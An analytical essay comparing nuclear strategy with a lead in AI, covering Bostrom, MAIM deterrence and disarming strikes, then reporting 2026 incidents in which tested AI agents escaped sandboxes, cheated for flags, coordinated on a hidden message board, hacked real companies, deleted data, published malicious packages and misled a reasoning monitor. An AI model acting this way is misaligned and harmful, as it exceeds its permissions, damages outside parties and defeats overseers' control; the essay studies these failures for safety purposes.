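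The book's best scene is the 1986 summit in Reykjavik, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons. They failed because the Soviets wanted to confine Reagan's space-based missile defence plan to the laboratory for ten years, and an adviser told Reagan that Congress would then stop funding it. Rhodes treats this as a great chance lost, but he also says that Gorbachev had got permission to make the offer by telling his colleagues in Moscow that it was only propaganda, so a deal might well have collapsed there.

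*Arsenals of Folly* is less reliable when Rhodes adds up the costs and benefits. He cites a study that found nuclear states losing about as many disputes with non-nuclear states as they won. That count leaves out any disputes that weaker states avoided. He also repeats an estimate that each extra dollar of civilian investment would have yielded 20 to 25 cents a year forever, a far higher return than economies normally earn.

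But the last chapters of the first book already cover Bohr's failure with Churchill, the committee that chose to use the bomb without warning, and the scientists' protests. One reader who works on AI governance and prefers *Dark Sun* overall still found these chapters the most powerful part of the first book. They probably suit an engineer at an AI company better than the sequels do, because the engineer's position is closer to a Chicago physicist's in 1945 than to an Air Force planner's in 1955. The chapters also describe Hiroshima through the accounts of people who were there. Barak wrote that it is easy to go numb at casualty figures and that these accounts had made him see what the weapon was.

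*Dark Sun* shows how determined Stalin was to have a bomb of his own, which makes it harder to believe that Bohr's plan needed only a better hearing in London. A reader who hasn't read it may come away with that impression. Rhodes wrote the book after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when he could talk to Soviet bomb scientists and use Russian sources.

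## Nuclear strategy applied to a lead in AI, 2014–2026

The United States gained little from being the only country with the bomb between 1945 and 1949. Several influential writers on AI expect a large enough lead in AI to be worth much more, and others have borrowed from nuclear strategy to work out how to stop anyone from gaining such a lead.

### From Bostrom's book to the Genesis Mission

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought getting one would depend largely on how fast AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes days, the project in front will probably finish before its rivals begin, whereas several projects will probably stay close together if it takes decades.

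Bostrom treated the American nuclear monopoly as a possible precedent for a lead in AI and asked why the United States had not used it to take over the world. He thought human governments hold back because they dislike risk, doubt that they would win and have trouble controlling their own people. A superintelligent machine pursuing its own goals might have none of these reasons. The years after 1945 are therefore poor evidence about how an AI acting for itself would behave, though they are still some evidence about how a government that owns one would behave.

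Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) turned the idea into a forecast with dates. He expected that AI could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and that huge numbers of copies would then make a decade of progress in a year or less. He also expected the US government to take charge of the leading project. He argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Goldstein and Salib single out his boldest military claim, that superintelligent AI could find an opponent's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

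The Gulf War is an awkward example for him, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the ultimatum before the war still failed.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI and data centre companies, and priority for supplies under defence procurement rules. The plan had the urgency of the Manhattan Project but not its government ownership, since private companies would have done the work. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to argue that a race to AGI would defeat its own purpose, because it would raise the risks of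 war and of losing control of the AI.

The government soon took up the phrase. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project, called the race for AI dominance the next Manhattan Project. That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order comparing it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission connects the department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research. It does not aim to build superintelligence, so the comparison is mostly about effort. But historian Niall Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) cites a White House document of March 2026 that describes "global AI dominance" as the national strategy, and a Chinese official could reasonably read that document together with the Genesis order.

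### Disarming a nuclear power

A country with far better AI would still face opponents with hydrogen bombs. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) lists what an attacker would have to do to disarm such an opponent. It must keep the defender from launching as soon as the defender's sensors detect the attack. It must find and destroy every missile submarine and mobile launcher, hit every silo almost directly, and shoot down any missiles the defender still launches. It must also be willing to break the nuclear taboo. Pimpale thinks this is physically possible and that countries have been safe because doing all of it at once costs too much.

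Pimpale expects AI to make weapons about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating engineering and paperwork. A country with a big lead could then afford several enormous projects. Radar satellites might detect the surface wakes of moving submarines, and laser satellites might see submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow each submarine once the satellites had found it. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down the surviving missiles.

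The tenfold saving looks too high on Pimpale's own figures. At two American rocket companies, research and development account for 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, the total cost would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require eliminating most of the manufacturing cost. Some of that cost could be cut, since an instrument that satellites use to find their orientation can sell for more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

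Missile defence needs an even bigger saving. In Pimpale's example, an attacker's missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so making interceptors ten times cheaper would only bring their cost down to the missile's. In Pimpale's favourable case, interceptors become a hundred times cheaper, at $100,000 each, while the attacker's missiles still cost $1 million.

The attacker would also need extremely high success rates. If the defender has 200 warheads, a first strike that destroys 95 per cent of them leaves 10. A defence that stops 90 per cent of those still lets one through, and one hydrogen bomb can destroy the centre of a large city.

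James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that any AI could make a leader confident of such an attack. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, he stresses that thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together the first time, and nobody can hold a realistic rehearsal. The defender can also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy submarines cannot follow. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's ports. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defence.

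AI would also help the defender hide. The Modern War Institute article suggests using underwater drones to imitate a missile submarine's signature and feeding false images into an opponent's satellite data. According to the article, any advantage in this contest would probably be short-lived and hard to measure.

Goldstein and Salib argue more simply that nuclear weapons are old technology. The first bombs contained no computers, today's are not on a network that someone could hack, and seawater limits how far useful sound travels, however clever the listener is. But they add that frightened governments might try to keep their deterrent by letting more officers order a launch, or by building a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Deterrence might then survive, but with a greater chance of accidental war.

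Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, although he adds that nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser worries. Without such an AI, his case is stronger than Pimpale's as long as the defender has time to respond. A disarming attack would be most plausible against a country that had a small arsenal and had not noticed how far behind it was.

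### What each route would change

The test for nuclear threats requires *G*/*C* (the challenger's gain divided by its loss in a war) to be greater than *S*/*T* (the target's stake divided by its loss). An AI lead could change these terms in several ways.

| Route | Effect on the test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the opponent's nuclear forces | Lowers *C*, since fewer weapons hit the challenger | Nobody can test the attack, and the defender can hide or add weapons |
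| Intercepting the surviving missiles | Lowers *C* | Bombs can arrive by torpedo, boat or truck |
| Using small, very accurate nuclear weapons | Lowers the part of *C* due to the international backlash | Other countries may object to any nuclear use |
| Cyberattack on nuclear command systems | Lowers *C* for a time | The systems are mostly offline, and repairs would restore them |
| Cyberattack on power, banks or transport | Raises *T* | Nuclear weapons already threaten much worse |
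| Faster growth in the economy and in weapons production | Lowers *C* in a conventional war | It does not remove a nuclear opponent's ability to retaliate |

Most of the routes work by reducing the challenger's expected loss from war. In the border province example, *G* is 10, each side would lose 1,000 in a war, and the target holds out until the risk reaches 2 per cent. The threat failed when the arsenals were equal. If AI gives the challenger a 60 per cent chance of disarming the target and thereby losing only 50, its expected loss falls to 430. It will then run a risk of up to 2.3 per cent, so the threat can just succeed.

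So the threat of a disarming strike could still give some leverage over smaller matters, even if no sane leader would launch one in cold blood. But President Kennedy made concessions in 1962 despite a large nuclear advantage. With the earlier numbers, even certainty of disarming the target would not give enough leverage over its heartland.

A decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense would make *C* lower than *G* for almost any demand. The challenger would then rather fight than drop the demand, so it would not need to bluff or leave anything to chance. No country has been in that position against a nuclear-armed major power.

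Pimpale's argument about small warheads works only if the nuclear taboo is mostly about the number of deaths. Precise weapons with little fallout might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, and Pimpale thinks countries are willing to start wars on the smaller scale. But since 1945 governments have also refused to use small nuclear weapons, even where few civilians would have died, which suggests they care about the precedent as well as the casualties.

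Economic growth would matter more in wars between other countries. Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear deterrence holds, the loser of an AI race could still defend its own territory but might lose its influence elsewhere. Nuclear threats over distant conflicts are hard to believe. The United States, for example, could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Such a loss of influence seems a much more likely result of an AI lead than world domination.

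### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They reject the commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project because it assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority. They expect a country about to lose such a race would sabotage the winner. If every major power knows this, none should dare to try for a monopoly. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

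Under MAIM, the United States and China threaten each other's AI projects rather than cities. Russia or another capable state could make the same threat. The main trigger for carrying it out is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and build their own successors. A country that started one might pull far ahead within months. It might also lose control of the resulting systems, which would give even its allies a reason to intervene.

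States would learn about these projects by spying. Security at most AI companies is weak, and the biggest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily. A state that found a threatening project could then respond in steps:

1. It gathers details of the project through spies and hackers.
2. It sabotages the project secretly, for example by getting an insider to tamper with the training data or the model weights.
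3. It attacks openly through computer networks, perhaps by disabling a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station.
4. It bombs the data centre.
5. It threatens other targets, which could lead to a wider war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to explain this ladder to one another in advance and to improve their cyberattack tools. They also want companies to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Later, inspections and chips that report their location could help a country tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots.

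Under MAIM, a country strikes first to prevent something it fears, rather than retaliating after an enemy attack as it would under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and say that critics are wrong to ask whether MAIM has the secure retaliation that made MAD work. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees this difference as the problem. He argues that the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

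MAIM also resembles the 1946 international control plan, under which an unlicensed uranium mine would have been a warning to everyone. Unlike that plan, MAIM has no international authority to decide what is allowed, so each country decides for itself.

### The objections to MAIM

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI progresses in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence, since each new step would look too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many AI systems designing the next generation by themselves is a usable line, and that threats can work without an exact one. For example, no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack would have to be before the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

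Vague threats sometimes work, but outsiders may struggle to tell when the proposed line has been crossed. AI companies already use AI in their own research, and a spy would have to find out whether people still made the important decisions. The companies might disagree with one another about when they had crossed the line.

Progress could also stay hidden. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres would miss better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that needed far less computing power than its American rivals, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. A government could therefore overlook a real breakthrough, or attack because it mistook a new cloud computing service for a military project. In 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive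 dust that showed the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. According to the Modern War Institute article, superintelligence would probably leave no equivalent evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that fear of sabotage will give governments a reason to accept inspections. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for others to notice. These points are fair, but MAIM would have to work before better inspections existed, and those are a long-term hope.

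Sabotage may only delay a project. Its owner can rebuild a data centre, move the training elsewhere or restore the weights from a copy. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran went on to install many more. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

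Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise the more basic difficulty that a country loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked. In the test, *T* is therefore hardly bigger than *S*. If the project is worth 600 to the leader and an attack would also destroy equipment worth 50, the leader should stop only if it thinks a successful attack is more than 92 per cent likely (600/650). To deter the leader when a successful attack is less likely than that, the threat has to include something worse, such as a wider war, which makes the threat riskier for the country that issues it.

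Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not stop a determined country from pursuing a monopoly. They say it would still help, because that country would have to spend money on protection, might choose safer research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody would dare to try.

The most serious worry is that MAIM would encourage early attacks. Arnold describes how each side could conclude that the other is about to strike and that it should strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies protected their projects well against hackers, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. An attack might also bring retaliation, since American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to leave their projects vulnerable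 for this reason. But that would also make it easier for criminals to rob the companies, and a government that thought it was winning would have little reason to agree.

In a collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, because the greatest danger is in the long period when nobody knows how close anyone else is. She may be right that this uncertainty is dangerous, but a faster race would leave governments less time to correct a false alarm.

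Hendrycks and his co-authors identify a real danger, since a government that expected its rival to dominate it permanently might well consider sabotage. Their claim that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace is less convincing. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make their infrastructure hard enough to damage that an attack would not be worthwhile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with ways to counter an opponent's new weapons. These plans would leave a country safer if its fears turned out to be wrong, but would help it less if it had correctly concluded that its rival was about to win.

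### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson thinks a period like 1945 to 1949 began in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The company expected others to match it within six to 18 months. Ferguson argued in June that for at least half a year, the United States had such a model and China did not.

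Ferguson fears that China might act before the United States uses this advantage. China might not need to invade Taiwan, where one company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Beijing could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave Washington to decide whether to fight over it. In May, Anthropic had called for the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and estimated that tighter export controls would give American companies about 11 times as much computing power as China's. Ferguson thinks China has good reason to find such plans threatening.

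He proposes détente, like the easing of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s. The United States and China would limit AI by treaty and work together to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, as the nuclear powers did with the bomb from the late 1960s. The American companies would sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public.

The nuclear precedent supports Ferguson's argument less than he suggests. He notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up. He thinks China should want to talk now because it is behind, but the country that is ahead also has to agree. Pimpale observes that arms control has worked when both sides gave up something similar, and that the leading country has little reason to sign a treaty that helps only its rival. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think the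 nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

China may also be less desperate than Ferguson believes. Karl Mueller, writing in the same RAND collection as Fearon, suggests that Beijing could let the Americans develop the technology first, copy the results by spying, and try to use them better. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese officials expected a gradual competition rather than a coming defeat. But he wrote that before Mythos, and public accounts of what officials believe may not match what they tell one another.

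Ferguson's best argument for restraint comes from the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran. The American military, which used AI to help find targets, said it hit more than 2,000 in four days. The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones, and in early June the United States still had no acceptable way to reopen it. AI probably played a smaller part in the campaign than the headlines implied, as Ferguson says. But the war shows how a country without nuclear weapons can refuse to give in to a far stronger enemy.

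### Whether a lead would be large or lasting

People who talk of a monopoly assume that one country can get far ahead and stay there. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal a leading model if it wanted to. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant design might take years to become a weapon, because scientists would still have to run experiments and factories make things. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took decades to change economies.

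The opposing argument is that a lead that hardly matters today could matter a great deal if AI starts to do its own research and progress speeds up. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old rate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that governments cannot base their security on the hope that this acceleration will not happen, particularly when the leading companies say they are trying to bring it about.

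Both sides could be partly right, because research on software can speed up much more than construction can. A country might get five years ahead in AI and still need several years to launch its satellites and build its interceptors. Its rival could use that time to hide submarines, copy the AI or attack. A short lead is most likely to matter in cyberattack, because a model can find and exploit software flaws without new factories.

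Being first may also matter less than using AI well. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country that doesn't reach advanced AI first could still come out ahead if it handles accidents and disruption better. But Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which competitors are especially likely to cause a disaster when they are closely matched.

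### How far the nuclear record carries over

Countries with nuclear weapons have been no better than others at forcing concessions, even from opponents without them. That record is a good guide to an AI lead that leaves the other side able to retaliate. In Fearon's example, the United States has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme, despite having a vastly larger economy and thousands more warheads. Making the American economy several times larger would not change what North Korea could do to Seoul.

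The record of nuclear threats is a weaker guide to what a country could do with AI attacks less destructive than nuclear ones. Nuclear threats often fail because nobody believes that a government would kill a million people over a border dispute. A threat to shut down a port for a day is easier to believe. The shutdown might kill nobody, the attacker could deny it, and no taboo as strong as the nuclear one forbids it. But a milder threat also frightens people less, and a government may prefer to put up with damage it can survive.

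A country also weakens a cyber threat by being specific about it. It can announce that it has a nuclear weapon without making the weapon less effective, but if it tells an opponent which computer systems it can break into, the opponent will repair them. It therefore has to make a vague threat, which the opponent may not believe, or prove its ability by carrying out an attack, which uses up some of that ability.

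A lead in AI could give a country more leverage over its rivals than nuclear weapons do if the lead came as a surprise. Countries in a dispute with a nuclear power usually know about its arsenal beforehand, but a government might suddenly learn that a rival's AI had made its defences ineffective. The closest precedent is Japan in 1945, when the atomic bomb took the government by surprise.

The record also offers little evidence about taking things by force, since a bomb cannot occupy a town. Large numbers of capable drones and robots could perhaps hold territory, and a country that had them might not need anyone's agreement to take it. This would seriously endanger countries without nuclear weapons, though an invader of a nuclear power would still have to overcome the threat of retaliation first.

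A country with a rapidly growing lead would have particular trouble with compellence, because the target has to believe that giving in will end the demands. The target would know that its opponent will be stronger next year and could come back with a bigger demand. It might resist, or attack the data centres, while it still could.

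## AI systems that left their test environments in 2026, compared with nuclear safeguards

Most arguments about a lead in AI assume that the leader can control its own systems. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had broken into the computers of organisations unconnected with the tests.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The most serious case began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a program and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved.

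Agents stuck on those tasks found flaws in a shared internal service and used the service to leave one another messages and reach the internet. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI, investigated with Redwood Research and counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material on the test.

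By then, most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. But they had also read online that the scoring would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the rest gave the agents control of servers, credentials for internal systems and access to five customer datasets. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Otherwise, the damage seems to have been small. Hugging Face found no altered software that had reached users, and an employee quoted in Fortune (2026) noticed that the agent had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates it.

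OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. In late May, while the models were still in training, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and saw agents on the internet. The people who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not know how much this mattered. They repaired the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had rebuilt the board and were back on the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its own agents with it on 20 July.

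### Tests left connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the Israeli company that built the tests, had left them connected.

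Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data and, Anthropic later added, deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The third model, an unreleased prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

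The same mistake at Irregular affected other developers. On 5 August Meta said that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness in an outside service during a test of the model's hacking ability. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Meta learned of this from Irregular. Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* reports that the model had altered the other company's internal environment. OpenAI had a similar case that week, separate from the one involving Hugging Face, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026).

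Google followed on 18 September. Its Gemini model was supposed to steal information from fictional companies, but on three occasions it got into real companies with the same names. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reported that the model guessed the passwords or found them in a public database. Google said that the model stopped each time and that no harm resulted.

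### OpenAI's pause and the November changes

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, tightened its test environments and extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring requires additional computing equal to about 20 per cent of the computing being monitored.

On 20 September, another model left its test environment. Its task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that when the model's searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. After it received an answer, it sent 18 more questions.

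Monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which left people unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

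OpenAI had written a safety case for this work, an evidence-based argument that it was safe. In it, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August |
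| Anthropic, earliest of the first three cases | April | 24 July |
| Google, three companies | May | July |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI, questions to a chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes |

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find the gaps first. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release.

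OpenAI also built a central system called Control Room, which must give permission before a research model produces any output. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* ("OpenAI has introduced Control Room, which stops an AI model in 35 seconds") reports that if Control Room fails, frontier research models stop until it works again.

This resembles the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, but AI developers have an easier choice than the generals had, because stopping a training run for no good reason wastes time and money, while a bomb that fails when ordered could lose a war. A company can therefore accept stopping too often, although the lost time and money will look larger if its rivals don't stop.

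### Gibbons on custody and wide use

Rebecca Gibbons argued in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that the way AI companies make money makes it hard to apply controls like those on nuclear weapons. The US military calls keeping its nuclear weapons safe, secure and usable only on proper orders "surety". Governments achieve this by keeping the weapons in their own custody, guarding them with soldiers and restricting their use. AI companies need to get their models to as many people as possible soon. Gibbons accepts that they have taken modest precautions, such as first giving Mythos 5 to a limited group who could repair weaknesses in their software. But Gibbons thinks advanced AI needs the same surety as nuclear weapons if it is as dangerous as some experts say, and doubts that models that spread so widely can have it.

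Gibbons uses the Hugging Face attack as the test case, but it fits the argument badly. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it got out while in the company's own custody. Gibbons also concludes from the attack that the agents' supposedly impossible task was possible, but most of them had got their answers by cheating. Wide distribution explains how customers come to misuse a model much better than it explains how a model gets out of a laboratory. Competition may still have contributed, since thorough checks delay a release.

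### Accidents, misuse, theft and disobedience

The cases at Irregular look most like nuclear accidents, because someone set up a system wrongly and nobody noticed. The models treated real companies as part of an exercise, the reverse of what happened in 1979, when American officers briefly faced an exercise that looked like a real attack. One mistake got past four companies' precautions because all four relied on the same tester, much as the break-up of one bomber over Goldsboro operated several safety devices at once.

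Gibbons' point about distribution is strongest for unauthorised use, which is harder to prevent with AI than with nuclear weapons. Few people can get near a nuclear weapon, governments vet those who can, and many weapons also need a code. A frontier model can have millions of legitimate users, so the company has to identify dangerous requests by their content. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute found general methods of getting past the safeguards on GPT-5.6.

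The Hugging Face attack also included a failure of authorisation. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A coded lock on a nuclear weapon guards against this kind of failure because the weapon cannot be armed without the correct code.

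The owner of a stolen warhead would notice it was missing, and the thieves would still have to get past its lock. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards. None of the four companies reported that weights had left its control. But OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and OpenAI restricted access to the weights of the model responsible.

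Nuclear weapons offer no parallel to a system that itself acts against instructions. Engineers protect a bomb against fire, crashes, short circuits and people, and the bomb does nothing to defeat them. An AI agent can try thousands of approaches. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through a barrier. The chance that at least one of 17,600 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9999¹⁷⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 83%

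This is only an illustration, because the agents' real attempts were not independent and many were not aimed at a barrier. But a safeguard that is strong enough against chance failures may be far too weak against an agent that tries many approaches. Some nuclear locks disable the weapon after a few wrong codes, and the nearest equivalent for AI is a monitor that stops a run at the first suspicious step.

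A model's own reasoning can mislead such a monitor. Anthropic tested one that reads what a model writes while working, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this.

### Learning from failures

The United States took decades to make its nuclear weapons safer, and it mistook test data for real warnings in 1962 and again in 1979. But a single government owned every American weapon and could order changes to all of them, an advantage missing in AI, where OpenAI's new rules apply only to OpenAI.

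AI companies have reacted faster. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Irregular reviewed its own work and warned its customers. OpenAI gave its data to outside investigators and published a full report in five weeks, whereas the US government kept important details of the Goldsboro accident secret for decades.

Google, which was slower to disclose its cases, learned of them in July and made them public in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* ("Google discloses. Its AI broke into three outside systems") cites Sydney Von Arx, the head of an AI safety organisation, who criticised both the delay and how quickly Google ruled out a more serious problem. The warning that got lost inside OpenAI in May also resembles Scott Sagan's finding that organisations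 in the nuclear forces learned little from their own close calls.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that Americans and Soviets shared expertise on restricting access to nuclear weapons, and suggests that rivals should do the same for AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

AI failures are also much easier to study, because researchers can rerun them. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in its records and varied the evidence that the systems it was attacking were real. When the evidence was clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring, which raised an alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face.

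Such experiments are possible only while the developer still has the records and controls the machines. So far developers have been able to stop every one of these systems, and the known harm has been stolen credentials, exposed or deleted data, and a lot of repair work. An explosion at Goldsboro would have killed many people before anyone could learn from it. A sufficiently bad AI failure could do the same, so smaller failures are worth studying closely.

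### Security lapses or early warnings

Irregular says that its cases involved neither an escape nor sophisticated hacking. Google does not classify its cases as misalignment, meaning AI acting against its developers' intentions, because Gemini mistook the real sites for part of the test. In July Anthropic also called its cases closer to an operational failure. On this view, the developers asked a model to attack something, told it that everything was simulated and accidentally gave it internet access, and they could have prevented the harm by checking the connection and watching the logs. Even OpenAI's agents were running without the protections that customers get, and the company found that its standard ChatGPT setup can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer.

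Others see early warnings. Transformer called the Hugging Face attack a "textbook case of misalignment and loss of control", and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, thinks the theory has become reality, but he overstates the case in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* by writing that Anthropic's models broke out of a sealed environment. The environment was not sealed.

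The best evidence for the second view is that Anthropic changed its mind. After its experiments, the company concluded that its models had explained away signs that the internet was real and had pursued the task recklessly. It also regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Nothing in its pre-release tests had led it to expect anything this severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Eastern Eye reports that Britain's AI Security Institute saw unauthorised action on the open internet in 10 of 122 tests. Mythos 5 accounted for almost all of the incidents, and in some it invented online identities to get malicious code approved.

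Poor security explains how most of these systems reached the internet, but not why some of them continued after seeing good evidence that their targets were real. OpenAI had also meant to close off both of its environments, but its models found a way out of each. Newer models will not necessarily behave better. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn because it was more deceptive than the model it was due to replace and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, according to the company's head of safety systems, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

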